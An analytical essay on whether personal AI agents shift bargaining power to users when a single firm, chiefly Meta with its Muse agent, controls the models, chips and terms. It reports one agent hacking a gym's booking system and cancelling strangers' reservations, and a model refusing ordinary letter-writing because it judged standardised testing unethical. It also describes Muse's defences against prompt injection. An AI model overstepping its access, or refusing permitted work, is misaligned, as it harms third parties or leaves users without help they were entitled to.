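# Does giving everyone a personal AI agent shift power when one firm controls the infrastructure?

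## What it means for a user to have bargaining power

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts for one person across apps and websites, for example by buying, booking or negotiating. By autumn 2026, people could pay for an agent that disputed bills with call centres. Grok Bot phones businesses, negotiates bills and makes appointments for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for its calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, describes American agents that search their users' bank statements for forgotten or duplicate subscriptions and raise them with customer service. Insurers and telecom operators had profited from customers who put off complaining. Some of the consumers in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents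 to handle annoying tasks* say the technology has saved them money.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in August 2026 that personal AI agents would move power from institutions to individuals. Critics replied that power stays with whoever runs the data centres, writes the terms and pushes the updates. They disagree partly about facts, but a good part of the disagreement is about what "power" means.

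Saving money with an agent may not give a user bargaining power. Suppose a woman pays $80 a month for her phone and $10 a month for an agent. The agent calls the telecom company, mentions a competitor's offer and gets the bill down to $50, which leaves her $20 a month better off than she would be without the agent. The discount lapses unless someone asks for it again every month, so she can't keep it if she cancels the agent. The agent's provider runs the model behind it and can change, price or stop it. The next month, the provider raises the subscription from $10 to $25. She pays because the agent still leaves her $5 a month better off.

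### Power over whom?

Suppose a user's agent saves her $30 a month on her telecom bill, and the provider then raises the agent's price from $10 to $25 a month without consulting her. She still has more capability than she did without the agent, because it gets things done that she had no time or patience for. She also has more bargaining power against third parties, such as a telecom company, landlord or shop, since the agent wins her the same $30 after the price rise. But she lacks bargaining power against the provider, which now takes $25 of that $30 instead of $10.

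In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) criticized his fellow sociologists for treating power as an attribute of a person rather than of a relation between two parties. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so calling a person powerful is "vacant" unless one says over whom. Emerson defined B's power over A as equal to A's dependence on B. That dependence is stronger the more A wants things that B can grant or withhold, and weaker the more easily A can get them elsewhere, taking into account the effort and expense of doing so.

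Emerson measured that power by the resistance B could overcome if B made a demand, whether or not B ever makes one. On this account, the provider had power over the woman from the time she came to rely on the agent, and the price increase only revealed it. The same account explains how one product can shift power in two directions. An agent that compares phone tariffs all day makes her less dependent on any single telecom company, because she can now easily reach the alternatives. But the better it does this, the more she wants the agent, and the more she depends on the firm behind it.

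*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes agents that act exclusively in their users' interests, unlike agents that platform companies control. A platform is a service through which other parties reach each other, under rules its owner sets. The paper argues that an agent advocate could browse a platform and bring back what is useful without the surveillance and targeted advertising. It would also weaken the platform's hold on its users, and two people who deal through such agents would escape the arbitrary power of the company between them. These benefits depend on each agent serving only its user. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) is less optimistic, because an agent may free people from a platform's interface only to substitute its own ranking and routing decisions. Gatekeeping would then pass from one company to another, without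 necessarily benefiting users. On this view, neither kind of company should be presumed to represent them.

### What an agent depends on

The provider's power over the woman comes from the infrastructure, meaning everything her agent needs to make that phone call.

Every sentence a user's agent produces takes computing time in a data centre, on chips she does not own. The chips' owner can ration that time, slow her agent down at busy hours, charge more or cut off her access. If the agent's provider rents its chips from another company, that company can do the same to the provider, and the effects reach the user indirectly.

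On the chips runs the model, the trained program whose quality decides how well the agent haggles. Its owner can swap it for a cheaper one, retire it, or train it to lean towards certain sellers. Of these the leaning is probably the hardest to notice. She sees a $50 bill and cannot tell whether an impartial model would have got her $45. (If she can download a model and run it on her own hardware, much of this control lapses.)

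The licence terms are the contract that sets who may use the model or service, for what, and when access can end. Whoever writes them can forbid a use, close an account or decide in advance who is responsible for a bad decision. The terms can also allow the provider to change them.

The update channel lets the provider change or withdraw the software without the user's consent. Unlike a kettle's maker, who loses control of it once it is sold, an agent's provider can alter the agent after a customer subscribes. The customer can keep using the old version only if the provider keeps it running.

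The last layer is the app or device through which she instructs the agent and the agent reaches her messages, contacts and payment methods. The owner of this layer can remove the app, block its access to the microphone or place a rival agent ahead of it. A record of her habits and standing instructions also builds up here or on the provider's servers. If she cannot take that record with her, her switching cost (what she would lose in money, time, data or learned habits by changing provider) grows month by month.

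The agent also needs access to the platforms it uses on the user's behalf. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* points out that a user's authorisation does not by itself give an agent an unrestricted right to enter a platform. Common technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, make cooperation possible, but they do not settle who decides on access, who earns from it or who is responsible for mistakes.

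Having a different firm own each layer is safest for the user only where the firms within each layer compete. If each firm is alone in its layer, each can add its own margin, and the user can end up paying more than she would to a single monopolist. Economists have known this about successive monopolies since the nineteenth century. By Emerson's test, the number of owners matters less than whether the user can replace any of them without too much expense or trouble.

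### The outside option and the split

The standard tool for working out how much of the agent's value the user can expect to keep comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash imagined two highly rational people who can both gain from a deal, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He started from what each has if they do not cooperate. For the user, this is her outside option, u0, which could be using a rival agent, using a free one, or spending an afternoon on the telephone herself.

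Nash then set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The two bargainers should not pass up an agreement that would make both better off. If their situations are symmetrical, the result should be too. Removing possible bargains that they would not have chosen anyway should not change their choice. He proved from these conditions that they will settle where the product of their gains is largest, with each gain measured against the outcome without cooperation. When the two can pay each other in money, and money is a fair measure of what they want, each gains the same amount of money from the deal.

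Let v be what the agent is worth to the user, c what it costs the provider to serve her, and p the price she pays. With a deal she has v − p, and without one u0. The provider has p − c with a deal and nothing without it. The product to maximise is therefore (v − p − u0)(p − c). It is largest at p = (v + c − u0)/2, and at that price

user's gain = u0 + (v − c − u0)/2.

She gets what she could have had anyway, plus half of whatever the deal adds.

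| Agent's value v | Cost c | Outside option u0 | Price | User's gain | Provider's gain | User's loss if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 110 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 10 |

A user who has no alternative to an agent worth 100 pays 60 for it, and she and the provider each gain 40. If the agent becomes twice as good, the price rises to 110 and her gain rises to 90. She is better off, but her share of the surplus is still half, and she is more dependent on the provider because she would now lose 90 instead of 40 if it cut her off. If the agent instead stays at 100 but she has an alternative worth 60, her gain rises to 70 and the provider's falls to 10, even though the agent has not improved and she never uses the alternative.

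Defenders of personal agents mostly talk about raising v, the value of using the agent, while critics worry about u0, what the user would have without it. Raising either one increases the user's gain, but only raising u0 increases her share.

The intuition for an equal split, according to Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, is that whoever has the bigger share loses more if bargaining breaks down, and so has less reason to be tough. That makes sense for two people negotiating in person, but it is much less obvious for a subscriber and a technology company.

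### Posted prices, patience and poor alternatives

The provider posts its subscription terms, and the user can only accept or decline them. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that models in which only one side makes offers give that side all the bargaining power, and they leave such models out of their survey because they hardly count as bargaining. A provider that knew exactly what the agent was worth to the woman would post a price just under v − u0. She would keep barely more than the value of her outside option, which is about 0, 0 and 60 in the three cases above.

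Users do better than this under actual posted prices, because the provider does not know each user's v and generally charges everyone on the same plan the same price. At a common price of 60, someone to whom the agent is worth 100 keeps 40, and someone to whom it is worth 200 keeps 140. A better agent can therefore leave its users with more than Nash's formula allows, as long as the price does not change and is the same for everyone. That may not last, because a firm whose agent reads its users' bank statements is unusually well placed to guess what each of them would pay.

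Even when the user and the provider trade offers, they are seldom equally able to wait. A household with bills falling due is less patient than a company with millions of other subscribers. In the model that Binmore and colleagues analyse, the parties take turns proposing a division, and both lose from delay. When offers follow each other quickly, each side's share comes to the other side's rate of impatience divided by the sum of the two rates. If the user is three times as impatient as the provider, she gets a quarter of the surplus, or 20 out of 80, whereas Nash's equal parties would get 40 each.

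The same model also gives outside options a smaller role. If a user must quit the negotiation to take a fixed alternative, the alternative affects the result only when it beats what she would have got by bargaining on. Two equally patient parties would split the surplus of 80 equally, 40 each. A rival agent worth 30 to her then changes nothing, because a threat to leave 40 for 30 is not credible, and a rival worth 60 gets her exactly 60. Nash's formula would give her 55 and 70. It applies, with the alternative counted in u0, when she goes on enjoying the alternative during the dispute, as with a second agent she already runs alongside the first, but not when she would have to leave to get it. A clumsy free agent is therefore more likely to restrain the provider of an excellent one when Nash's formula applies. Under posted prices, a free agent worth 30 to her sets a floor, since she will leave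 if the deal is worth less than that.

### Hold-up

The formula does not account for the order of events, which matters to the woman with the phone bill. She signed up at $10, and the price rose to $25 after her accounts were connected and she had stopped keeping track of the tariffs herself. Economists call it hold-up when one side imposes worse terms after the other has committed itself.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), which credits Victor Goldberg with the phrase, explains the mechanism with a printing press. The owner of a press installs it for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, though, the next-best customer there would pay only $3,500. The publisher can now claim that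 business is bad and push the price down almost that far, shifting about $2,000 a day from the owner to itself. The owner will keep printing because every alternative is worse.

This does not require a monopoly in the ordinary sense. The press owner may have had a dozen publishers to choose from before the press was installed, and the publisher gained its power only afterward. So lively competition for new subscribers does not by itself protect existing ones. In the earlier example, the user kept 70 because her alternative was worth 60. If switching after a year would cost her 40 in lost records and retraining, her outside option drops to 20, and the formula gives her 50 and the provider 30. A provider that posts its price and knows her position could take the full switching cost of 40.

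A contract gives the user only limited protection. Klein and colleagues observe that the press owner can credibly threaten to remove the press mid-contract, even though that would be illegal, because even a short delay hurts a newspaper badly. They use the word "opportunistic" only for broken agreements, so it doesn't cover a provider whose terms let it change the price at will, but the user is no better off than if the provider had broken an agreement.

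Klein and colleagues' evidence on farmland is closer to the case of an agent. In California in 1974, farmers fully owned 25 per cent of the vegetable and melon farms but 82 per cent of the fruit and nut farms, because people prefer to own land before they plant trees on it. Long leases still occur, even for orchards and buildings, which Klein and colleagues attribute to the rent being easy to specify and the landowner being unable to spoil the land during a dispute. They expect such leases to fail where the landowner also controls the irrigation or electricity. A provider that can update a user's agent has similar control, since it can make the service worse without changing the price.

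The wish for future business is mostly what keeps a provider from exploiting its users. A firm that cheats its customers loses later sales, and Klein and colleagues reason that this loss weighs most on firms whose sales are growing fast, which is why their customers can trust them on looser terms. That protection weakens as growth slows. They raise the case of a franchise chain that stops growing and could then profit by terminating all its franchisees together, though they know of no evidence that any chain has done so systematically. Similarly, an agent provider has good reason to be generous while it is signing up many new users, but less reason once nearly everyone who wants an agent has one.

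### Leaving and organising

A user can cancel or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. He observed that a supplier listens more to customers who could leave, but that when leaving is easy, many customers leave instead of complaining.

One user among a billion has little bargaining power by either Nash's or Emerson's measure. In Nash's model, she and the provider get equal shares because each would lose 40 if they failed to agree, but negotiating with her would cost a real provider more than 40. In Emerson's terms, the provider hardly depends on her because it can get what she supplies from anyone else. If a hundred million users left together, the provider would lose 4 billion, enough to make negotiating with them worthwhile.

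Emerson identified exactly four ways the weaker party can rebalance a relation, all open in principle to a user of a personal agent. She can want the agent less, or find other sources for what it does. She can give the provider a greater stake in keeping her, which is how valued members of a group gain status, but this is not much use to an anonymous subscriber. Or she can join with other users so that the provider can't fall back on them. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party adjusts her values until the demand stops hurting. For example, she may decide that $25 is a reasonable price for the agent, which makes her more comfortable but leaves her just as exposed to the next increase.

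His example of monopoly is a lender with many home builders who depend on it for capital and are connected only through it. A second lender would help every builder, even if they never met, by reducing the first lender's power. A builders' association would instead increase the builders' power. Agent users are in the builders' position. A rival provider would help them as long as each user could switch, while an association would help only if they acted together and could withhold something the provider values.

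Users may have bargaining power. A data centre, like the press, costs a great deal to build and much less to run, so a provider facing a mass departure should prefer cutting its price to leaving machines idle. How far it would cut the price depends on what it could earn without those users. The press owner could fall back on a second publisher at $3,500 a day, and a provider with other firms queuing for its chips can similarly let the users go.

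## Meta's plan: the 2026 essay and the Muse agent

Mark Zuckerberg signed Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, four weeks before the company released a personal agent. The essay is about 6,500 words long and covers jobs, disease, data-centre towns and competition with China. Zuckerberg bases his case for giving everyone an agent on one argument about safety that runs throughout the essay.

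### From disagreement to distribution

AI labs try to align their systems, which means training them to act reliably on good values. Zuckerberg thinks this cannot work for a single "superintelligence" (AI more capable than people) that serves everyone, because people want different things and their values conflict. Such a system would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to all of them.

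He then looks at how democracies and markets already cope with conflict. People and institutions with competing interests check each other, and none of them has to be especially good for this to work. Where a few individuals, companies or governments hold the power, or an AI does, everyone else comes off worse. He concludes that the way to make superintelligence safe is to distribute it widely, in a balance that favours individuals. Alignment then takes on a different meaning: an agent should share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, and not its maker's. (One leading model, he reports, refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical.)

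The objection to a single benevolent AI is persuasive, and some of Zuckerberg's critics accept it. It is a weaker argument for giving everyone an agent, because checks and balances need parties that are independent of each other. A legislature can restrain an executive partly because the executive cannot close it down, but a company that runs a billion people's agents in its data centres can switch them all off. Zuckerberg comes close to this point when he says that several frontier labs, with models that have different values, would further enhance the balance. He treats the other labs as an improvement to a balance that already exists among users. But they provide most of the balance for a user in a dispute with her provider, because she could switch to one of them.

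He also does not want everyone to have equal power. He thinks those who defend society against criminals should have more computing power than the criminals and sometimes better models, and that the government should receive unfinished versions of new models before the public gets the final ones. He also thinks labs should reserve some computing power for AI that improves itself, as long as the "significant majority" of computing power serves people's own goals. These exceptions may be sensible, but they make safety depend on the right parties having more power than the rest, and the labs would largely decide how much more.

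### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg bases much of his argument on three thought experiments. In one, he writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other.

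Suppose a tenant and her landlord have equally strong claims to a $1,000 deposit, so each would get $500 with equally good representation. If only the landlord has an agent, the tenant gets $200. If she has an equally good one, she gets $500. Her agent moves $300 from the landlord to her, which is the kind of shift Zuckerberg promises. Tenants without lawyers already face landlords who have them, so the gain could be large.

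If instead neither side had help to begin with, the tenant would get $500 both before agents existed and after everyone had one. Without an agent, though, she would now face the landlord's agent alone and get $200. The agent is again worth $300 to her, although it only keeps her where she was. If a sole provider could serve her for $20 and they split the surplus equally, as in Nash's solution, she would pay $160 and end up with $340. If competition between providers brought the price down to $20, she would end up with $480. If Meta gave the agent away, she would have the full $500 for as long as it stayed free. Universal access can therefore put users on equal terms with each other while making each of them more dependent on a provider.

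If a user's dispute is with Meta, her AI lawyer runs on Meta's computers. Meta trained it and can replace it before the hearing. A client who learned that her human lawyer worked under such conditions would find another one. Zuckerberg's example includes only the two litigants, so it doesn't show what happens when one of them supplies the lawyers.

In his cybersecurity example, Zuckerberg argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, the same capability would harden and update every system. His evidence is that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws. The argument also depends on defence being easier than attack, or at least faster, since an attacker may still succeed against a defender with equally good tools.

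404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes a less comfortable case. An Australian man asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes, and it hacked the gym's reservation system and cancelled other people's bookings. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that the gym was vulnerable because it had no comparable agent defending it, but those members still lost their places that week.

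404 Media also complains that the future he describes is mainly good for Meta. This is probably true, but it doesn't refute him, because he relies on Meta's self-interest. The company gets its billions of users only if they trust the product. The complaint that he ignores people who may not want an agent is harder to answer, because a tenant who declines one in the deposit dispute gets $200.

The business example has the same gap as the lawyer example. In it, a single company with superintelligence would outcompete all others, while a market in which every company had it would stay dynamic. Two rival bakeries with the same agent would be level with each other, but either would fall behind if it alone lacked the agent. A supplier that earned money from one of the bakeries, for instance by selling it advertising, would also not be neutral between them.

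### Promises that bear on Meta's own power

Several of Zuckerberg's commitments concern what users could expect from Meta. He says Meta will offer free versions to billions of people and sell additional computing power through a "dynamic auction", which he says will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable.

He gives no rules for the auction, but the two claims fit a common type in which all the winners pay the same price, set just high enough to keep demand within capacity. Suppose Meta has three units of computing time to sell, and four people who want one unit each bid $50, $40, $30 and $10. The three highest bidders win and pay $10, because at any lower price all four people would want a unit. If Meta offers only two units, the price rises to $30. So the auction can find the lowest price for a given capacity, but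 Meta still affects that price because it chooses how much capacity to offer.

Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, who studies media innovation at the University of Oslo, objects in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) that auctions also follow purchasing power, not human need. The $50 may come from a rich man with a trivial errand and the $10 from someone who badly needs help. Brandtzaeg does not apply this objection to the lawyers, but it weakens that example too. A landlord who outbids his tenant gets more hours of work from the same superintelligent lawyer. Zuckerberg's best answer is the free version, which is a good answer if the free agent can compete with a paid one.

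He also promises a fully private mode, in which even Meta cannot see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. He compares it to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, whose encryption keeps the company from reading messages. This privacy would make it harder for Meta to base each user's price on what she would pay, but it would not stop Meta from raising the price for everyone or retiring the model. Meta has made rules for rival AI assistants on WhatsApp despite the service's encryption.

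Open models would weaken Meta's position more directly, since people can run them on their own hardware. Zuckerberg says Meta will resume releasing some. Intel has announced support for Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model for agents that run locally.

Finally, he writes that it would be in nobody's interest for him alone to decide how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors are therefore to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. A founder who controls the votes can normally replace directors who oppose him. The directors' new power, as he describes it, also covers only the safety of releases, so a user whose subscription price doubled could not appeal to them.

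Meta has tried to share control before. Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, recalls that the company, then called Facebook, let users vote on some of its policies in 2009 and later abandoned the scheme. It then created the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions about what people may post, which has also largely fallen short of expectations. Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, endorses the plan's aims and thinks AI needs companies that build for ordinary people when so many labs build for large enterprises. But he questions whether Meta will follow through. Meta soon did so on access, releasing a free agent nineteen days after his article appeared. The earlier schemes, however, were about control, which the company could take back after granting it.

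### How Muse works

Meta launched that agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up in the first six weeks, according to company figures in Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026).

Each user gets a virtual machine, an isolated share of a computer in Meta's cloud that behaves like a separate computer. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says this machine holds both the agent and the user's data. When a user asks Muse to lower her telecom bill, for example, her message goes from the app to her virtual machine, where the agent program plans the work with the help of Muse Spark, Meta's most capable model at the time. Before the agent takes an action that reaches the outside world, such as emailing the telecom company, a separate process called the Sentinel checks the action and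 allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes permissions that distinguish reading from writing and that she can limit to one task, service, transaction or period. Muse can use her passwords and payment details without seeing them, and she can review a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Meta's executives told Axios they did not want the agent to ask about every small step, because people who get too many requests start approving them without looking.

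The separation guards against instructions that strangers can hide in the many emails and web pages an agent reads. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's engineers designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. Muse therefore runs in a closed compartment of the virtual machine. Even the "root" account there, which can do anything on an ordinary Linux computer, has no special rights outside the compartment. The Sentinel runs outside the compartment, and the agent cannot override it. Other models and classifiers, also outside, inspect what goes to Muse Spark and what comes back. Meta offers up to $300,000 to anyone who reports a valid flaw.

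These look like good protections against strangers, but they do not protect users from Meta. The company designed and operates the layer outside the compartment, and Sheasha writes that it will change the system as threats change. Users benefit from this update channel because it can fix security holes, but it also means that the cybersecurity thought experiment does not apply to the machine that runs the agent. Muse may one day secure its user's laptop against criminals, but Meta has built it so that it cannot lock Meta out of the machine it runs on.

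Muse's free version comes with 100 million tokens a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). A token is a fragment of text about four characters long. Heavier users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month, so Meta launched with fixed prices rather than the essay's auction. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users.

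Meta could shrink the free allowance instead of raising prices, and it has to pay for free users' computing time somehow. Muse carries no advertising. Wang said the company was exploring commerce as a source of revenue, and by the British launch in November it had partnerships with Sainsbury's, Argos, easyJet and other large firms. If sellers come to pay for the agent, Meta will have a financial interest in which shops it recommends, whether or not it ever acts on that interest.

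Meta is now signing up millions of new users, so by Klein and colleagues' reasoning it has good reason to be generous until that growth ends.

### What Meta can see

At launch, company policy did not allow Meta to look inside users' virtual machines, but it was technically able to. David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta's AI division, told Wired this, according to SiliconANGLE. A Muse user may have connected her email, calendar, bank and health records, so such access could reveal a lot about her.

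Meta also promised not to share conversations with its advertising systems and to let users tell Muse to forget particular things. It may use their queries by default, but they can opt out of having their interactions train its models. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* calls these real commitments that Meta can revoke, since for now the promise about advertising is "a policy rather than a property of the system".

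Meta's planned remedy is Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot access. In September Meta promised this version for "later this year". Radar Digital, reporting on the British launch in late November, describes the free and paid plans but mentions no confidential version, so users probably did not have the key by then. How much it will protect depends partly on where the model runs. Muse sends some data out of the virtual machine for Muse Spark to process, and the key would not by itself protect that data once it leaves.

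Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that, according to internal instructions the magazine reviewed, Muse maps its users and their contacts, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. Besides affecting privacy, a detailed and constantly updated record makes the agent better and makes it harder for users to switch to another one.

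### Who decides what

The division of control at launch looked roughly like this:

| Matter | The user decides | Meta decides |
|---|---|---|
| Apps and accounts | Which to connect, and whether Muse may only read or also act | Which ready-made connections to build |
| Emails and purchases | Whether to approve them | How the Sentinel works |
| Memory | What Muse should forget | What Muse has instructions to record |
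| Training | Whether to opt out | That opting out is necessary |
| Advertising | Nothing | Whether conversations stay out of its ad systems |
| Access by staff | Nothing, until she holds the key | Whether anyone may look inside |
| Price | Which plan to take, if any | The free allowance and the price of each plan |
| Model | What to ask of it | Which model runs, which filters inspect it, and when either changes |
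| Terms of service | Whether to accept them | What they contain, within the law |

The user has the most control over how Muse deals with other people and companies, such as whose emails it reads, what it buys, and whether it may argue with the telecom company. This is more control than many employers of human assistants would give a client. She has less control over her own relationship with Meta, where she can only change a few settings or leave.

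The terms of service could be more useful to her if she fell out with Meta. She would want to know how much notice Meta must give before raising prices, on what grounds it may suspend her account, and where she could bring a dispute. She would also want to know what would happen to her data if Meta withdrew Muse, and whether she could export her records in a form that another agent could use.

Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA (2026), holds that ordinary consumer law covers personal agents, so their terms must be fair and the product clearly described. It opened talks with Meta some weeks before the launch on 24 November, and Meta changed its terms before anyone in Britain had signed up. The CMA announced afterwards that the changes made the terms fairer for consumers. Radar Digital reports that the regulator did not specify which clauses changed, so the talks may or may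 not have covered price rises, suspension and export. The CMA has not formally approved Muse and may still intervene.

According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta has also committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that will let the data protection regulator's officials examine the technology and users' experience of it as the product develops. Because the scheme is voluntary, Meta could presumably leave it, but it would still be bound by data protection law.

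Meta had good reason to listen, since a regulator can take it to court and speaks for every consumer in the country.

### Can competition answer the critics?

Brandtzaeg's main criticism is that personal agents create an "illusion of decentralization". He argues that the companies that own the infrastructure keep the power that seems to pass to individuals, because they decide which models exist, how those models behave and what they cost. The table supports most of this argument.

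The essay's best reply is competition. Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He says rivals copy innovations within months and even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. If he is right, a provider that treats its users badly will lose them to another whose model is nearly as good. On this view, it hardly matters that Meta decides what it charges for Muse.

This reply is less convincing because a user would have to replace more than the model. By Zuckerberg's estimate, switching from the best provider to the runner-up would set her back perhaps two months of progress, which few people would notice. But after a year with Muse, she would also lose its notes on her family, work and habits, the permissions she has set and its connections to her accounts. Fierce competition between models protects her only as far as she can take these things with her or rebuild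 them easily.

Zuckerberg also replies that people will not adopt agents they distrust. If billions of people come to use personal agents and scrutinise them, he argues, then the labs must have solved the problem of aligning agents with individuals' interests. But billions of satisfied users would show only that the agents were better than nothing. The tenant who would get $200 without an agent would gladly use one that slightly favoured landlords and got her $450. She would still be $250 better off, and she would have no way of knowing about the missing $50.

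Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two researchers in Singapore writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compare Meta's plan with Facebook's subsidised access in developing countries, which Zuckerberg defended in 2015 on the ground that everyone deserved access to such tools. They write that the main beneficiary turned out to be Facebook, which expanded into new markets. They think that rapid and poorly moderated expansion let harms such as the spread of hate speech in Myanmar grow, though they do not claim that subsidised access caused them. Superintelligence delivered through Meta could likewise make users more capable while strengthening the company's market position and its control of the technology.

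A defender of the essay can accept nearly all of this. On Emerson's account, a woman in Manila may gain power over her bank while Meta gains power over her, and she may reasonably think it a good trade. Whether it remains a good trade depends on what she could do if Meta changed the terms. Open models are a better answer to that concern than free access, because developers in the region could adapt them to local languages and run them without renting anything from Meta. Those developers would still need chips and reliable electricity, and Trajano and Luyt point out that access to these is very uneven across Southeast Asia.

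Brandtzaeg also objects that Zuckerberg imagines society as billions of individuals who each pursue private goals with private help, and competition does not resolve this objection. He argues that problems such as climate change and inequality call for collective decisions, which a better assistant for each person will not produce. Similarly, in a dispute over Meta's terms, ten million separate agents could not replace an organisation of their users. In Britain, a public regulator negotiated fairer terms for users, who did not have to ask for them.

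## Experiments in which AI agents bargain for people

Ten million agents might at least make an organisation of their users cheaper to set up. This is part of a broader argument for personal agents that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. He argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. It rarely is, because the two have to find each other, work out what a deal is worth, agree on terms and check that both keep to them. Economists call the money and effort this takes transaction costs, and AI agents can do much of the work.

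### Deals that are now too much trouble

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to make many things worth doing that people now don't attempt. Suppose a man could save $40 on a year's broadband, but finding the right tariff would take an evening that he values at $60. He doesn't switch, and his supplier keeps the $40. An agent that did the search for $1 would leave him $39 better off. The researchers also expect gains where one side deals far more often than the other. A family buys a home perhaps once a decade, while the professionals it deals with handle sales every day. An agent that had learned from millions of sales could narrow that gap.

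Agents can also wait more easily, because their negotiating uses computing power instead of a person's time. An agent could start haggling over a summer rental more than a year ahead, with many landlords at once. In Binmore and colleagues' model, this should help a tenant who is less patient than her landlord, but not if the landlord also gets an agent and waiting becomes easier for both in the same proportion. An agent also cannot postpone the day she has to move out of her old flat.

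Shahidi and colleagues do not predict that users will keep all the gains. When agents make it easy to apply for jobs, employers can receive so many applications that choosing between candidates becomes harder. Sellers may respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare, and a firm that learns a user's preferences from her agent can set a price for her alone. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected it to eliminate them.

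A user's gains also depend on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the user brings to a platform from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends her for the visit. The borrowed agent works better with the platform's own tools but may steer her towards whatever suits the platform. The agent she brings can compare several platforms, though any of them may slow it down or block it. But few people will build their own models, so even the agent she brings comes from a company. Meta's Muse, for example, is the user's own agent when it shops at a supermarket, but it is closer to a bowling-shoe agent when it deals with Meta.

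### Coalitions of agents

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, extends the argument to groups in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one of his examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents, each of whom would accept the extra pollution for $100. Together they could ask for $1 million, but nobody will spend weeks organising the neighbours to get $100. Their agents could find each other, add up the claims and name one price almost instantly, which Krier compares to a "digital union". Obadia (2026) has based a research programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency, on the same hope that agents can mobilise, negotiate and verify cheaply for the people they represent.

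Krier also proposes a bargaining club for homeowners who face a developer. Each owner privately enters the least she would accept, and software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. He argues that owners then do best to be honest, because exaggerating may prevent the deal and doesn't increase the owner's own payment. This is true of most members but not all. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the lowest common price that satisfies them all is $30,000. The first owner gains nothing by entering $15,000, but the third can raise the price to $35,000 by entering that amount, if the developer will pay $105,000 in total. Krier would discourage such hold-outs with a fee that rises with the price they claim.

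Users could in principle form a union against their own provider, since agents make organising easier. But their agents would have to find each other while running on the provider's computers and under its terms, which could forbid it. Krier relies on competition to prevent such abuse, assuming that switching will cost almost nothing and that users will quickly identify and abandon agents that serve someone else.

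Antitrust law may be another obstacle. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people who produce information, such as writers and journalists, bargain jointly with AI companies over its use. It recommends that regulators declare that such groups do not violate antitrust law, and a union of agent users might need a similar assurance.

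### Project Deal

Experimenters have mostly tested the more modest claim that an agent can make a good deal for one person. The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because the participants traded things they actually owned. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene, even to approve a purchase.

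The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and handed over the goods. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants were still broadly satisfied. They rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

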